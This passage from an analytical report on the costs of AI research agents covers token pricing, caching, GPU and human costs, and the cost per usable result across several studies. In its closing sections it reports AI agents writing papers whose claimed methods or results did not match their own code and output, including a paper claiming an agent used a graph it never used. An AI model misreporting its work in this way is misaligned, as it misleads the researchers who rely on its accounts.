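| Input tokens sent | 3.45 million | 11.9 million |
| Output tokens | 25,000 | 50,000 |
| Cost without caching | $14.30 | $48.60 |
| Cost with caching | $1.76 | $4.43 |

The 50-step run contains 118,000 distinct input tokens, but the harness sends each one 29 times on average. With caching, storing these tokens costs $0.59, rereading them costs $0.67, and the output costs $0.50.

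In a real project described in *Semi-Autonomous Formalization of the Vlasov-Maxwell-Landau Equilibrium* (2026), a mathematician used Claude for ten days to formalize a plasma physics result in Lean. Claude read 2.8 billion tokens and wrote 11 million over 27,186 turns, an average of about 103,000 read and 400 written per turn. The harness kept the average down by condensing the history each time it reached about 175,000 tokens. The paper estimates a list-price cost of $6,300 with caching and $42,700 without it, a saving of 85%. *Don't Break the Cache* (2026) measured savings from caching of 41% to 80% across 500 agent sessions with four models.

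The saving depends on how the harness arranges its calls. As *Silent and Costly* (2026) explains, a provider reuses stored text only if the new prompt begins with exactly the same words, so after a change near the beginning, the rest of the prompt counts as fresh input. Stored text also expires after five minutes, or after an hour if it was written at a higher rate. An agent that waits half an hour for a training run will lose a five-minute cache. In the 50-step example, storing the full history again would cost 59 cents, compared with about 2 cents to read it from the cache.

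Small differences in cache use can distort a cost comparison between systems. *LEVER* (2026) compares two systems that search for mathematical proofs using the same DeepSeek model. One keeps a single long conversation and got 93.7% of its input from the cache, while the other starts many short ones and got 86.2%. At the paper's listed prices, the second system's input cost about 78% more per token. To keep caching from affecting the comparison, the researchers priced both systems as if 90% of their input came from the cache.

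### Other ways to price the same work

The half-price batch rate suits large numbers of independent requests, such as grading answers. Agents can rarely use it because each step depends on the result of the previous one, and Anthropic doesn't offer it for the agent sessions it hosts. Anthropic also negotiates discounts case by case, so an outsider can't work out what a particular laboratory paid.

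The list-price value of the tokens that a subscription buys can vary. Each dollar that Soltani Moakhar and colleagues spent on subscriptions bought about $6 worth of tokens in the competition test, $11 in the first five research papers and $15 in the last two. How much work another team got from the same plan would depend on the provider's usage limits and how fully the team used them.

Credits and gifts can reduce the bill to nothing. *EconCSLib* (2026) describes a project to translate economics papers into Lean with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. By early June 2026, the project's input tokens alone would have cost $14,353 at OpenAI's listed rates. The author used a $200-a-month subscription, received for free.

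OpenAI's figure of $2,400 a day per researcher is based on list prices. Running its own models may cost the company much less, although it can't sell the computing it uses for research. Gartner (2026), a consultancy, predicts that providers won't pass on all of their future savings to business customers, so the gap between list prices and providers' costs could widen.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, can be priced by the cost of renting the hardware to run them. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues do this for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which generates about 6.9 million tokens per competition problem. They assume that eight rented H200 processors together produce 2,500 tokens per second, so a problem takes 6.1 GPU-hours and costs about $18 at $3 per GPU-hour. At half that speed, the cost would double. Several companies also sell access to open-weight models, on differing terms.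 *Numina Fuse* (2026) used two services that charged nothing for cache writes.

A single study can mix these methods. *LeanFlow* (2026) ran GPT-5.5 on a single month's $200 subscription. It ran the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 on eight H200 GPUs at the Swiss university EPFL, with an estimated price per token in Swiss francs. Its tables list calls and tokens because the two costs weren't directly comparable.

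| Price basis | What the sum represents | Can a reader reproduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| List price | What a customer without discounts would pay on that date | Yes, with token counts by type, the model and the date |
| Batch rate | The published price for work that can wait | Yes, if the source says which calls used it |
| Negotiated discount | What one customer paid | No |
| Subscription | A flat fee | Only the fee, not the amount of work it buys |
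| Free credits | Little or nothing | Only after conversion to list price |
| Developer's internal cost | The company's expense for running its own model | No |
| Open weights, rented processors | GPU-hours times a rental rate | Yes, with the hardware, speed and rate |
| Open weights, owned processors | A share of equipment, power and staff | Only by assuming an hourly rate |

### How a dollar figure ages

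At Opus 5.5's October 2026 prices, the tokens for Theo's seven papers would cost about $8,000 instead of $13,681, assuming the newer model used the same number of tokens. Most of the saving comes from cache reads. In October 2025, Anthropic charged a tenth of the input price for cache reads on every model. A year later it charged a twentieth on Opus 5.5, and its November price for Fable 5.2 is a fortieth.

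The cost of a fixed level of ability falls faster than this, because cheaper models catch up with older, more expensive ones. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) puts the decline at very roughly five- to tenfold a year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve 27% of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Each token cost more, so the bill fell only about threefold. Epoch AI cautions that benchmarks may overstate the ability of small models trained to imitate larger ones, and that these small models tend to be less reliable on other tasks.

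*The Price of Intelligence* (2026) cites Emberson and Roodman's faster estimate of about thirteenfold a year since 2023. The paper's own index of the price per completed task cannot show whether that price was rising or falling, because all its token counts came from the summer of 2026.

Newer models also tend to use more tokens, which partly offsets falling prices. *Razavi-Bench* (2026), a test of reasoning about electronic circuits, compares models from before 2026 with models released since July. On questions that both groups answered correctly, the median cost of a correct answer fell only from 5.2 cents to 3.9 cents. It fell because cheaper models became able to answer correctly. Within each question, a correct answer became more expensive, because answer length grew faster than token prices fell. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which had the top score, wrote about 3.5 times as many tokens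 per answer as Gemini 4 Argon, which has the same price per token.

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that recent training methods improve models largely by helping them make good use of longer outputs, so users must keep paying for those outputs. Epoch AI agrees that the initial cost can be high but expects it to fall. In its example, if the fastest declines continue, a task that costs $50,000 when a model can first do it would cost $5,000 after one year and $500 after two.

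Repeating the AI Scientist's 2024 experiments to the same standard should now cost much less than $15 per paper. But developers of research agents usually spend the savings on better models and longer runs, as they did with the system's second version, so the cost per paper may not fall.

### Why token counts outlast dollar totals

A reader who has the token counts by type can recalculate the cost of old work at new rates, as with Theo's $8,000. *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (2026), a study of models that control robots, reports tokens and model calls alongside cost for this reason. A dollar figure depends on both the system's usage and the provider's prices, and only the usage describes the system.

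Estimating a bill requires a breakdown of tokens by type. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP* = RE* (2026) records 30.0 billion input tokens and 86 million output tokens for another large Lean project. At Opus 5.5's prices, 30 billion input tokens would cost $6,000 if all of them were cache reads and $120,000 if none were. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) could give only upper bounds on the cost of its Claude, Gemini and GLM runs, because the providers' records for those runs did not show cache use.

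The bill also depends on the model version. The plasma physics paper prices its tokens at Claude Opus 4's rates. Opus 4.6 was available by then at one-third of the price for every type of token. If the mathematician was using that version, the list-price cost was about $2,100, not $6,300.

Raw token totals are a poor guide to cost across models, partly because models split text into tokens differently. In *Switchcraft* (2026), a small Qwen model had lower list prices than GPT-5 nano but cost 29% more per query. It split the same input into about twice as many tokens and also wrote more. The software vendor eesel AI reports in *Claude Fable 5.1 pricing* that Claude models since Opus 4.7 split the same text into roughly 30% more tokens than earlier Claude models.

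Models also differ in how many reasoning tokens they use. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight models on the same nine sets of tasks. Gemini 3 Flash used 208 million reasoning tokens and Claude Opus 4.6 used 24 million, but Gemini still cost less, at $643 compared with $768. GPT-5.2 cost $527, although its list prices were about 4.5 times Gemini's. In 22% of the 252 comparisons between two models, the one with the lower list price cost more. *The Price of Thinking* (2026), a later report from the same research, puts this share at about one in three of 336 comparisons. One model's token counts therefore can't show what another model would cost, even for the same task.

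## Which expenses do the figures leave out?

Developers' best-known figures, from $15 per paper to $100,000 for an attack on a cipher, all leave out human work. Most also leave out the cost of building the system and checking its results, and several leave out processors. How much they leave out depends on the project. In one materials study, processors probably cost several times as much as the language models. In a study of DNA, building and debugging the system used more tokens than the search that produced the result.

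### Computing for experiments

Including the price of processor time roughly doubles the AI Scientist's $15 figure, even though its experiments were tiny. Simulations in the physical sciences can need far more computing. *MatHarness* (November 2026) describes a project in which agents studied copper-zinc alloys, which serve as catalysts for making methanol, to learn how molecules on the metal's surface affect where the zinc atoms sit. The simulations took about 970 GPU-hours on H100s and older V100s. The researchers give no dollar price, but at the October 2026 rental rate of $2.74 an hour for an H100, the simulations would cost about $2,660. The actual cost is probably lower, because V100s generally rent for less.

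That count is more complete than most because it covers all 191 simulation runs, including restarts and tests of the numerical settings. The researchers report only 58 of those runs as results, and counting just those would have left out spending that the project needed.

The model bill is much less certain. The researchers paid partly through monthly Claude subscriptions and partly by the token, and they kept no central record of tokens. They estimated the total at no more than the low tens of dollars, based on the measured price of individual calls. The most expensive call they measured, a detailed audit by Claude Opus 4.8, cost about $0.006. At that model's list price, $0.006 covers 1,200 fresh input tokens or 12,000 cached ones, with nothing left for the answer. That seems very little for an audit that is supposed to inspect files and the agent's full record.

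The estimate also seems to omit the largest user of tokens, the research agent itself. It lists calls for audits, discussions among models, literature checks and writing, but not the roughly 10,000 turns in which the agent did the research. If the agent also ran on Opus 4.8 and read 100,000 cached tokens per turn, about the average in the plasma physics project that used Claude, its cache reads alone would have cost $500. Computing would still have cost more than the models, as the researchers concluded, but about five times as much rather than a hundred times.

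*Grow a Research World for AI-Scientists* (Lu, Konan and Liu, 2026) presents Scientist World, a collection of 1,000 research tasks that agents built from published machine learning papers. For each paper, the agents reproduce the main result, turn it into a task with a scoring program, package the files and check the whole package. Other agents can then try to beat the published method.

The team's computing pool had 48 GPU nodes (16 each with A100, H100 and H200 processors) and four nodes without GPUs. The hardware list doesn't include prices or running times. It also doesn't give the number of GPUs, since a node is a machine that may hold several. The last column below estimates costs from the team's usage records, at $2.74 per GPU-hour and Claude Opus 5.5's October 2026 rates. These estimates are illustrative because the team rotated between GPT, Claude, MiniMax and GLM models, some of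 which are cheaper than Opus 5.5.

| Resource | Median per task | Total for 1,000 tasks | Total cost (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours | 0.4 | 2,286 | $6,264 |
| CPU-hours | 6 | 28,338 | – |
| Input tokens | 28 million | 51 billion | $10,200 if all cached, $204,000 if none |
| Output tokens | 163,000 | 231 million | $4,620 |

At these rates, even the lowest possible token bill is more than twice the GPU bill, and a task costs between $21 and $215 to build. The table also shows why a median is a poor basis for estimating a total. Multiplying the median of 0.4 GPU-hours by 1,000 tasks gives 400 hours, but the real total was almost six times as high because a minority of tasks used far more than the rest.

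A laboratory that tests an agent on one of these tasks pays only for the trial, which may use up to 30 GPU-hours. Lu, Konan and Liu count an hour on any type of GPU equally and acknowledge that a trial on faster GPUs can therefore fit in more experiments. At AWS's lowest list prices, 30 hours would cost $44 on an A100 and $142 on an H100.

The building cost to add to each trial depends on which tasks one chooses to count. In the main evaluation, 16 models attempted ten of the 1,000 tasks in two modes, for a total of 320 trials. Splitting the average cost of building a task among the trials that used it adds between about $0.70 and $7 per trial. Splitting the cost of building all 1,000 tasks among the 320 trials adds between $66 and $671.

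### Development

Few developers record what they spent before their system worked, but Smith (2026), an independent researcher, does so in *The Little Scientist*. Smith built a system in which an agent forms a hypothesis, predicts a score, writes code, tests it and compares the result with the prediction. The system was meant to invent an algorithm for finding motifs, the short recurring patterns in DNA that certain proteins bind to. It ran on GLM-4.7, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

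The first search lasted 13 days, used 97.6 million tokens and stalled. Smith found that the artificial test data poorly predicted performance on real DNA, and that the system was deleting its diagnostic reports before the agent could read them. A second agent, meant to suggest new approaches, used another 33.5 million tokens. After Smith repaired the system, a new ten-day search used 97.9 million tokens and produced an algorithm that was faster and more accurate than a standard tool.

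Development therefore took 131.1 million of the 229.0 million tokens, or 57%. Smith puts the total cost of the tokens at "a few hundred dollars", plus $21 for the server, which had no GPU. The next table is calculated as if the 229 million tokens cost $300 and every later project needed another 97.9 million tokens.

| Projects sharing the development | Development tokens per project | Total tokens per project | Cost per project (calculated) |
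|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 131.1 million | 229.0 million | $300 |
| 10 | 13.1 million | 111.0 million | $145 |
| 100 | 1.3 million | 99.2 million | $130 |
| Search alone | 0 | 97.9 million | $128 |

The full token cost is 2.3 times the search cost for one project, but only 13% above it for ten. Adding more projects after that makes little difference.

This calculation assumes that development doesn't have to be repeated. Smith makes a similar assumption in estimating that a new field would take about 100 million tokens and two weeks. But one of the main faults in the first search was its test data, and a new field needs new test data. If half of the development had to be repeated for every project, ten projects would use an average of 170 million tokens each instead of 111 million.

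The larger omission is Smith's own time. The repairs ran from 22 June to 19 July 2026, but the paper doesn't give the hours they took. If they took 40 hours at $50 an hour, they would add $2,000, and a single project would cost $2,300 instead of $300. If the repair costs were spread over ten projects, each project would cost $345 in tokens and labour, still 2.7 times the cost of the search alone.

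It is also unclear how much of the successful search was necessary. Smith reports that the best score came after about 10.2 million tokens and that the remaining runs were used to confirm that no better score would follow. If so, nine-tenths of the search was checking. But the paper also dates the best score to the last day of the search. The 10.2 million figure may have come from counting the 64 evaluated versions of the algorithm as agent runs, of which there were 500.

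The "few hundred dollars" leaves out Smith's later test of whether the system's elaborate procedure had helped. That test cost far more than building the system. Each run with the full procedure took 111.4 million tokens. Just one of the versions compared required ten such runs, which used about 1.1 billion tokens, nearly five times as many as the whole original project. At the rate assumed above, that is about $1,460.

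The full procedure did not justify its extra token use. Fifteen independent attempts used about 15 million tokens, and the best of them could be expected to score higher than a run with the full procedure. A minimal prompt, with little more than the problem and the last attempt, scored highest of all. On a separate benchmark of real DNA, the best algorithms from all three approaches were almost equally good. A user who inherited the full system would therefore use about seven times as many tokens per run for no better result. Removing the procedure would not recover the money already spent on it, but it would end the running costs.

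### Human work

Only a few studies record how long people spent designing tasks, supervising agents, choosing among outputs or checking results. Others record a proxy for that time, such as the number of reviews.

| Study | Human work | Recorded as |
|---|---|---|
| Beel and colleagues | Installation, template, ideas and review | 30 hours |
| The ten-week study of neural network design | Supervision | 1–2 hours per active day |
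| Anthropic's attack on weakened AES | Learning the field, checking, writing | Several hundred hours, estimated |
| FARS | Reviewing finished papers | 55 reviewers, 282 reviews |
| The August alignment study | Checking benchmarks | About 25 examples and 25 responses per candidate |
| *MatHarness* | Supervision, approval and correction | 16 interventions |
| Smith | Repairing the system | Calendar dates |

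The list of interventions in *MatHarness* is the most detailed account of supervision among these, but the number of interventions is a poor guide to their cost. One set the research question, three corrected technical faults, one imposed a rule for rejecting implausible results, and two changed the direction of the project. The other nine were approvals at points where the project could have gone several ways. In the first, someone chose among the models' proposals and approved the plan of experiments. In the last, someone approved the final claims.

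The researchers divide this work into two kinds: work that builds the system's abilities and work that every project needs. The technical corrections and the rule are the first kind, because the team wrote each one into the system's instructions and the same fault did not come back. That leaves 12 interventions for a typical project. At $50 an hour, they would add $150 if each took 15 minutes. If each took half a day, because the person had to read the results before deciding, they would add $2,400, almost as much as the processors cost.

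The researchers expect the first part to shrink towards zero as later projects share it. This is plausible for faults that can happen in any simulation, such as a damaged checkpoint file. But their evidence comes from a single project, so nobody yet knows how many new faults a second one would bring. The 16 interventions also don't appear to include the work of the specialists whose knowledge went into the system's instructions, or of those who verified the main scientific claims.

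Selection is the easiest of these jobs to overlook because it leaves no trace in the finished paper. The AI Scientist's workshop paper depended on people choosing among ideas and manuscripts, and the system's developers recorded no hours for that work. Task design can also be easy to miss when it happens long before the run. Lu, Konan and Liu avoided this recurring human expense by having agents build every task, with no person reviewing any of the papers. That moved the expense to the token bill, where it can at least be counted, but people still had to design the building process first.

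### Checking and rework

Zeng and colleagues want studies to account for all their costs. They point out that model prices are falling sharply, while checking and correction can still take weeks or months. They cite the price of a model at the level of GPT-3.5, which fell from $20 to $0.07 per million tokens between November 2022 and October 2024. If a project's tokens become cheaper but a person still needs a day to check its results, a figure that leaves out that person's time covers a shrinking share of the cost.

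Zeng and colleagues' main example of the gap between a model call and a reliable finding is a project to replicate experiments in cancer biology. They report that each replicated paper cost an average of $52,574 and took 197 weeks. The project's own account, *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021), gives a final cost of approximately $53,000 per experiment rather than per paper. The project completed 50 experiments from 23 papers, so if that figure is an average over those 50, the cost was about $115,000 per paper, more than twice what Zeng and colleagues report. The 197 weeks do refer to a paper, and run from its selection to a journal's acceptance of the replication.

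Neither amount is a good estimate of the cost of checking a computational paper, because most of the reasons for the expense are physical. In one case, the team waited more than a year for a legal agreement to obtain a piece of DNA that the original researchers had offered to share, then gave up and remade it. In another, injected tumour cells did not glow as they should have, so the team had to select brighter cells and run a pilot study in mice before testing the drug. Animal experiments needed an average of 30 animals, a quarter more than the originals, to have a good chance of detecting the effect. The work involved 48 laboratories and contract research companies, and the experiments alone took an average of 90 weeks.

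Someone checking a machine learning paper can copy the code and data at almost no cost and repeat a failed run overnight. Second Look Research estimates that rerunning a paper's experiments on a new model costs at most $5,000 once working code exists. Applying the laboratory figure to machine learning papers would overstate the cost of checking them at least tenfold.

Incomplete reporting is one difficulty that does carry over. None of the 193 experiments that Errington and colleagues set out to replicate was described fully enough for them to design a replication without asking the original researchers for details. Published code can have similar gaps. Automated systems have an advantage if their developers keep the records, as the *MatHarness* team did with raw outputs, failed runs and the reasons for each decision. Keeping these records costs little, and later checkers don't have to reconstruct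 the work.

Errington and colleagues also defend the expense, suggesting that $53,000 is modest compared with what other researchers lose by building on a finding that doesn't hold up. The same reasoning applies to computational work, though both sums are smaller.

*MatHarness* describes rework that made a project slightly more expensive but corrected its main conclusion. The draft paper claimed that the shape of a metal surface determines whether a molecule called formate draws zinc to the surface or drives it away. An auditing agent objected that the two surfaces being compared also differed in how much formate they carried. New simulations with matching amounts showed that a small amount of formate drew zinc to both surfaces, so the claim was wrong.

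Other rework produced nothing new. One simulation restarted from a damaged file and kept returning to an early step, using a GPU without making progress. Checking only that the GPU was busy would not have revealed the problem.

Scientist World has the clearest record of how often work had to be redone. The agents build each task in nine passes, two of which only verify what earlier passes produced. Later checks sent 37% of the tasks back at least once, for a total of 573 reversals. If each reversal meant repeating one pass, rework added about 6% to the 9,000 passes in the basic plan. The team's totals for tokens and GPU-hours already include this rework. It covers only errors that the agents caught, and people who use the tasks will have to deal with any that they missed.

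### When marginal cost is the right figure

Developers have a reasonable case for reporting only a marginal cost. Someone deciding whether to run an existing system has no reason to count what its developers spent, because that money is already gone. Smith's failed first search, for example, is no reason to avoid the version that works. A marginal cost can also be taken directly from the records of a run, whereas a full cost depends on how many projects the developers expect to complete. Two developers with identical systems and spending could therefore publish very different full costs.

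Marginal cost is also the better figure for comparing two models in the same harness or deciding whether to extend a run, because the development cost is the same either way.

The defence works only if the figure includes everything the next run will require. For another project like the one in *MatHarness*, that means processors, model fees, a dozen or so human decisions and the final check by specialists. Model fees may be less than a fifth of that project's marginal cost.

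The marginal cost also depends on whether the next run is on the same problem or a new one. The AI Scientist needs a new template only for a new topic, so the 15 hours that Beel and colleagues spent writing one count toward the marginal cost only when the topic changes. Similarly, Smith would need new test data for a new biological problem but not for another attempt at finding motifs. Developers who report a marginal cost should therefore say whether they assume the user already has the template or test data.

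Full cost is the right figure for a laboratory calculating what a research programme cost, and for any work that will not be repeated. A signature scheme, for example, only needs to be broken once, so no later project of the same kind will share the cost of the harness, the failed attempts or the weeks of checking.

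## What does a usable result cost once failures are counted?

Counting failures can turn a cost of a few dollars into hundreds or thousands. CodeScientist's experiments cost $4.23 each in 2025, but its developers spent about $176 for every finding that survived their checks. DeepScientist's developers spent about $4,800 for every idea that beat the method it started from. In ResearchArena, a 2026 study, agents wrote 117 papers for about $9 each, but none was good enough for a leading conference, so the cost of such a paper is unknown.

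### The formula and its assumptions

Suppose an attempt costs C on average and succeeds with probability p. A hundred attempts cost 100 × C and produce about 100 × p successes, so the cost per usable result is:

**C ÷ p**

The cost per success is the cost of one attempt divided by the success rate. An experiment that costs $10 and succeeds one time in five costs $50 per success, and if a model never succeeds, the cost is infinite. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) proposed this measure for language models, adapting it from the economist Farrell's 1957 work on productive efficiency and a 1977 extension to producers whose output depends partly on chance.

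By the same formula, spending more on each attempt lowers the cost of a success only if the success rate rises by a larger proportion than the spending. Erol and colleagues tested majority voting, in which a model answers a question three or four times and the most common answer counts. Voting did not lower the cost of a correct answer on any of their six sets of problems. Three answers cost three times as much as one, so voting with three answers would have to triple the success rate to break even.

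The cost per success, C ÷ p, is an average, and a budget set at that average will often run out before anything succeeds. With a success rate of 5%, a success takes 20 attempts on average, but there is a 36% chance that all of the first 20 fail. Someone who wants to be 95% sure of at least one success needs to pay for 59 attempts.

These calculations assume that attempts are independent, so that a failure says nothing about the next try. Research agents often break this assumption by failing at the same step every time. The formula also assumes that recognising a success costs next to nothing. That was true for Erol and colleagues, whose problems had known answers, but a research finding has no answer key. If checking an attempt costs K, the formula becomes:

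**(C + K) ÷ p**

If one in five $10 experiments succeeds, each success costs $50. If every experiment also needs a $40 check, a success costs $250, because the user pays to check the four failures too. A cheap filter, such as discarding code that crashes, reduces the number of attempts that need the expensive check. If only a share s of attempts needs it, each success costs (C + sK) ÷ p, where C is the cost of an attempt, K is the cost of a check, and p is the share of attempts that succeed.

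### From 250 experiments to six findings

*CODESCIENTIST* (Jansen, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) reports success counts at several stages. The team's system combines ideas from research papers with a library of working code examples. They used it to study how language model agents behave in simulated environments such as text games. The system proposed about 2,000 ideas. An expert picked 50 and added a few sentences of advice to each, and the system then tried to build and run each experiment five times, mostly with Claude Sonnet 3.5.

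The 250 runs cost an average of $4.23 each, or $1,057.50 in total. The next table shows that total divided by the number of results that met each standard.

| Standard | Number that met it | Cost each (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Run started | 250 runs | $4.23 |
| Run completed | About 103 runs (41%) | About $10 |
| System flagged the result as interesting | 19 ideas | $56 |
| At least two of three outside reviewers found the paper sound and new | 13 ideas | $81 |
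| Finding also survived a code review and an attempt to replicate it | 6 ideas | $176 |

The drop from 13 to 6 is the most informative, because the outside reviewers saw only the papers. Four of the seven findings that failed at this step had passed all three reviewers. In three of those four, the effect disappeared when an expert reran the experiment with more samples. Another paper reported that an agent did better when it built and verified a graph of its surroundings. The code built the graph, but the agent never used it and chose its actions at random.

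Faults like this are expensive to find. The average program was 506 lines long, and Jansen and colleagues warn that the faulty code may be only a line or two in a program that otherwise does what the paper describes. They don't price the checking. If each of the 57 outside reviews took an hour and each of the 19 code reviews and replications took four, the checking would cost $6,650 at $50 an hour, more than six times the cost of the runs. Each of the six findings would then cost about $1,285 instead of $176.

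The expert who chose the ideas also lowered the cost. In an earlier pilot without human input, the system tried 100 ideas and produced two findings that passed the internal review. If each idea had again taken five runs at $4.23, those findings would have cost about $1,058 each, six times as much as with the expert. When the researchers repeated the 50 ideas without the expert's advice, they got four of the same six findings, at about $264 each. Both comparisons rest on very few successes, and the researchers caution that results vary a lot between identical runs.

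All six findings were modest. One was that a language model's confidence in its predictions is a poor indicator of whether they are right. Other researchers had already shown this for different tasks. A user who needed a more important result would have counted fewer successes, possibly none.

### When the more expensive model is the better buy

*Autonomous Science Bench* (Wen and Liu, 2026) reports October costs and success rates for current models. Its six campaigns are based on published laboratory studies of subjects such as enzymes, lead sensors and magnetic alloys. In each campaign, an agent receives some measurements, orders more over three or four rounds, and then delivers a program that predicts how well untested designs will perform. To pass, the agent must find enough good designs and rank the untested ones accurately. Ten models attempted each campaign three times, for a total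 of 180 trials.

GPT-5.6 Luna passed 28% of its trials for $6.91 in total, or $1.38 per success. GPT-6 Astra passed 72% for $190.22, or $14.63 per success. Luna's cost per success was about a tenth of Astra's, but software did all the checking, at almost no cost. The next table adds an assumed checking cost for every trial and includes GPT-5.6 Terra, a model priced between the other two.

| Model | Success rate | Cost per trial | Per success, free checking | With a $5 check | With a $25 check | With a $100 check |
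|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 28% | $0.38 | $1.38 | $19.38 | $91.38 | $361.38 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 44% | $2.87 | $6.45 | $17.70 | $62.70 | $231.45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72% | $10.57 | $14.63 | $21.56 | $49.25 | $153.09 |

Luna is the cheapest of the three if a check costs less than $3.75, Terra if it costs between $3.75 and $9.46, and Astra if it costs more. At $50 an hour, $9.46 pays for about 11 minutes of a person's time. Few people could check a research result that quickly, so Astra, though the most expensive model, would usually be the cheapest to use for work that needs human checking.

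Laboratory costs have the same effect as checking costs, because every attempt incurs them. The benchmark has no laboratory costs because it replays recorded measurements or, in one campaign, simulates them. The smallest campaign allows 30 measurements per trial. Even at a dollar each, these would add $30 to every attempt and make Astra cheaper per usable result than Luna or Terra.

A stronger model may also be the only way to solve a particular problem. If every Luna trial had an independent 28% chance of success, four trials would be as likely to produce a success as one Astra trial, for $1.54 instead of $10.57. But Luna's success rate varied by problem. It failed all three trials on catalysts that produce oxygen from water, while Terra passed all three for $6.49. Luna also failed all three on magnetic alloys. Three failures don't prove that a model can never succeed, but they suggest that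 its chance on those problems is below its average.

Astra was the only model that passed every campaign at least once. Its costs per success on the six campaigns add up to about $95, somewhat more than six times its average of $14.63, because the harder campaigns took more attempts. Choosing the cheapest successful model for each campaign would have cost only about $10.50 for all six, but a user could identify those models only after running all 180 trials, which cost $558.

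The choice of standard can also change which model is cheapest. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed only two trials, at a cost of $3.93 per pass, compared with $1.38 for Luna. But Sonnet's rankings of untested designs met the standard in 11 trials, and Luna's in only six. For a user who needed only the ranking, Sonnet would have cost $0.71 per success and Luna $1.15.

All these amounts are for benchmark campaigns, not published findings. A pass means an agent reached a set score on a problem with existing data, a fixed range of designs and a clear goal. The $14.63 doesn't include the cost of choosing the question, and nobody had to show that the answer was new.

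### Twenty-one successes from about 5,000 ideas

In *DeepScientist*, Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) set their system the harder goal of beating the best published methods on three AI problems. It generated ideas with Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored them, and tested the most promising with code written by Claude Opus 4. The researchers report using more than 20,000 GPU-hours and spending about $100,000. Of nearly 5,000 ideas, the system tested about 1,100, and 21 improved on the existing method. That is about $4,760 and 950 GPU-hours per success.

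The reported costs are approximately $5 to generate an idea, $20 in model fees to test one, and $150 for the further experiments and paper that follow a success. The last column of the table applies these amounts to each problem, assuming all 21 successes went on to the final stage.

| Problem | Ideas | Tested | Successful | Success rate of tests | Stage costs per success (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
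| Finding which agent in a team caused a failure | 1,077 | 196 | 12 | 6.1% | $925 |
| Detecting text written by AI | 2,472 | 600 | 7 | 1.2% | $3,630 |
| Making a language model write faster | 1,330 | 312 | 2 | 0.6% | $6,595 |
| All three | 4,879 | 1,108 | 21 | 1.9% | $2,367 |

With the same system and prices, a success on the hardest problem cost seven times as much as one on the easiest. The improvements also varied in size. The best method for finding the faulty agent was more than twice as accurate as the old one, while the best method for faster writing gained only 1.9%.

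The stage costs add up to about $49,700, half of the reported total. GPU time may account for the rest, since 20,000 GPU-hours at $2.50 each would cost $50,000. But the GPU figures are hard to reconcile. The researchers say each test took about one GPU-hour, which would make about 1,100 hours in all. They also estimate that testing all 5,000 ideas would have taken 100,000 GPU-hours, or 20 per idea. The 20,000 hours may include idle time and side experiments.

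Choosing which ideas to test was worth the expense, because almost none succeeded when the researchers tested 100 randomly chosen ideas for each problem. The system generated 4.4 ideas for every one it tested. Those 4.4 ideas cost $22 in total, slightly more than the $20 test.

Better coding could have saved more. Experts examined 300 failed tests and found that about 60% had stopped because of coding errors, so they didn't fairly test the ideas. If that share holds for all the failures, only about 456 tests ran properly, and 4.6% of those succeeded. If every test had run properly and succeeded at the same rate, the system would have had about 51 successes instead of 21 for roughly the same money.

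The success rate also depends on how ambitious the system's goal is. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) describes a system that tries to improve on a single existing paper. Its developers needed about ten ideas for each success, compared with more than 200 for DeepScientist, and they attribute the difference partly to their more modest goal. They still report that finding a successful idea takes a great deal of computation.

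A higher standard raises DeepScientist's cost per usable result further. The $100,000 project produced five papers, at $20,000 each. An automated reviewer accepted three of them, which raises the cost to about $33,000 per accepted paper. Three human experts then spent an average of 55 minutes reviewing each paper. They praised the ideas but found the experiments too limited, and no paper reached an average score of 6, the level for a borderline acceptance. The project therefore produced no paper that met the human reviewers' standard, although several of its methods did work better than the ones they replaced.

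### Papers that look sound until someone opens the files

The automated reviewer was more generous than the human ones. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, May 2026) investigated this gap on a larger scale. It introduced ResearchArena, a simple harness that gives a coding agent a topic and brief guidelines and leaves the rest of the work to the agent. Claude Code (running Opus 4.6), Codex (GPT-5.4) and Kimi Code (K2.5) each wrote three papers on each of 13 topics in computer science. The 117 papers cost about $1,000 in total, or $8.55 each.

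An automated reviewer that read only the manuscripts gave Claude Code's papers an average of 5.45 out of 10, and human submissions to ICLR 5.42 after weighting for the conference's acceptance rate. The three agents then reviewed every paper again with access to its code, logs and results, and Claude Code's average fell by 0.85 points. Finally, two of the researchers inspected each paper alongside its files.

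The table shows what a Claude Code paper cost by each standard, assuming its 39 papers cost the same on average as the other papers. They may have cost more, since Claude Code worked for 13 hours per paper and Kimi Code for about four.

| Standard | Papers that met it | Cost each (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Finished | 39 | $8.55 |
| Automated review of the manuscript amounted to an acceptance | 16 | $21 |
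| Automated reviewer scored the manuscript 6 or more | 8 | $42 |
| Agents with access to the files gave an average of 6 or more | 1 | $333 |
| Good enough for a leading conference, according to the researchers | 0 | No finite figure |

An automated review costs very little, but it is a poor substitute for the checks lower in the table. On human-written papers, the same reviewer in effect accepted 76% of those that ICLR had accepted and 52% of those it had rejected. If one in ten of a system's papers were good enough and the reviewer were equally accurate on them, only 14% of the papers it approved would be good, compared with 10% of all the papers. A person would still have to read about seven approved papers to find one good one.

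Opening the files showed mismatches that were not apparent from the manuscripts. The reported results or methods did not match the code and output in 31% of Claude Code's papers, 5% of Codex's and 77% of Kimi Code's. At $8.55 per paper generated, each paper without such a mismatch cost about $9 from Codex, $12 from Claude Code and $37 from Kimi Code. A paper could report its work accurately and still not be useful. Zhang and colleagues judged that 41% of Codex's papers had too little evidence, often because they tested an idea on one small dataset.

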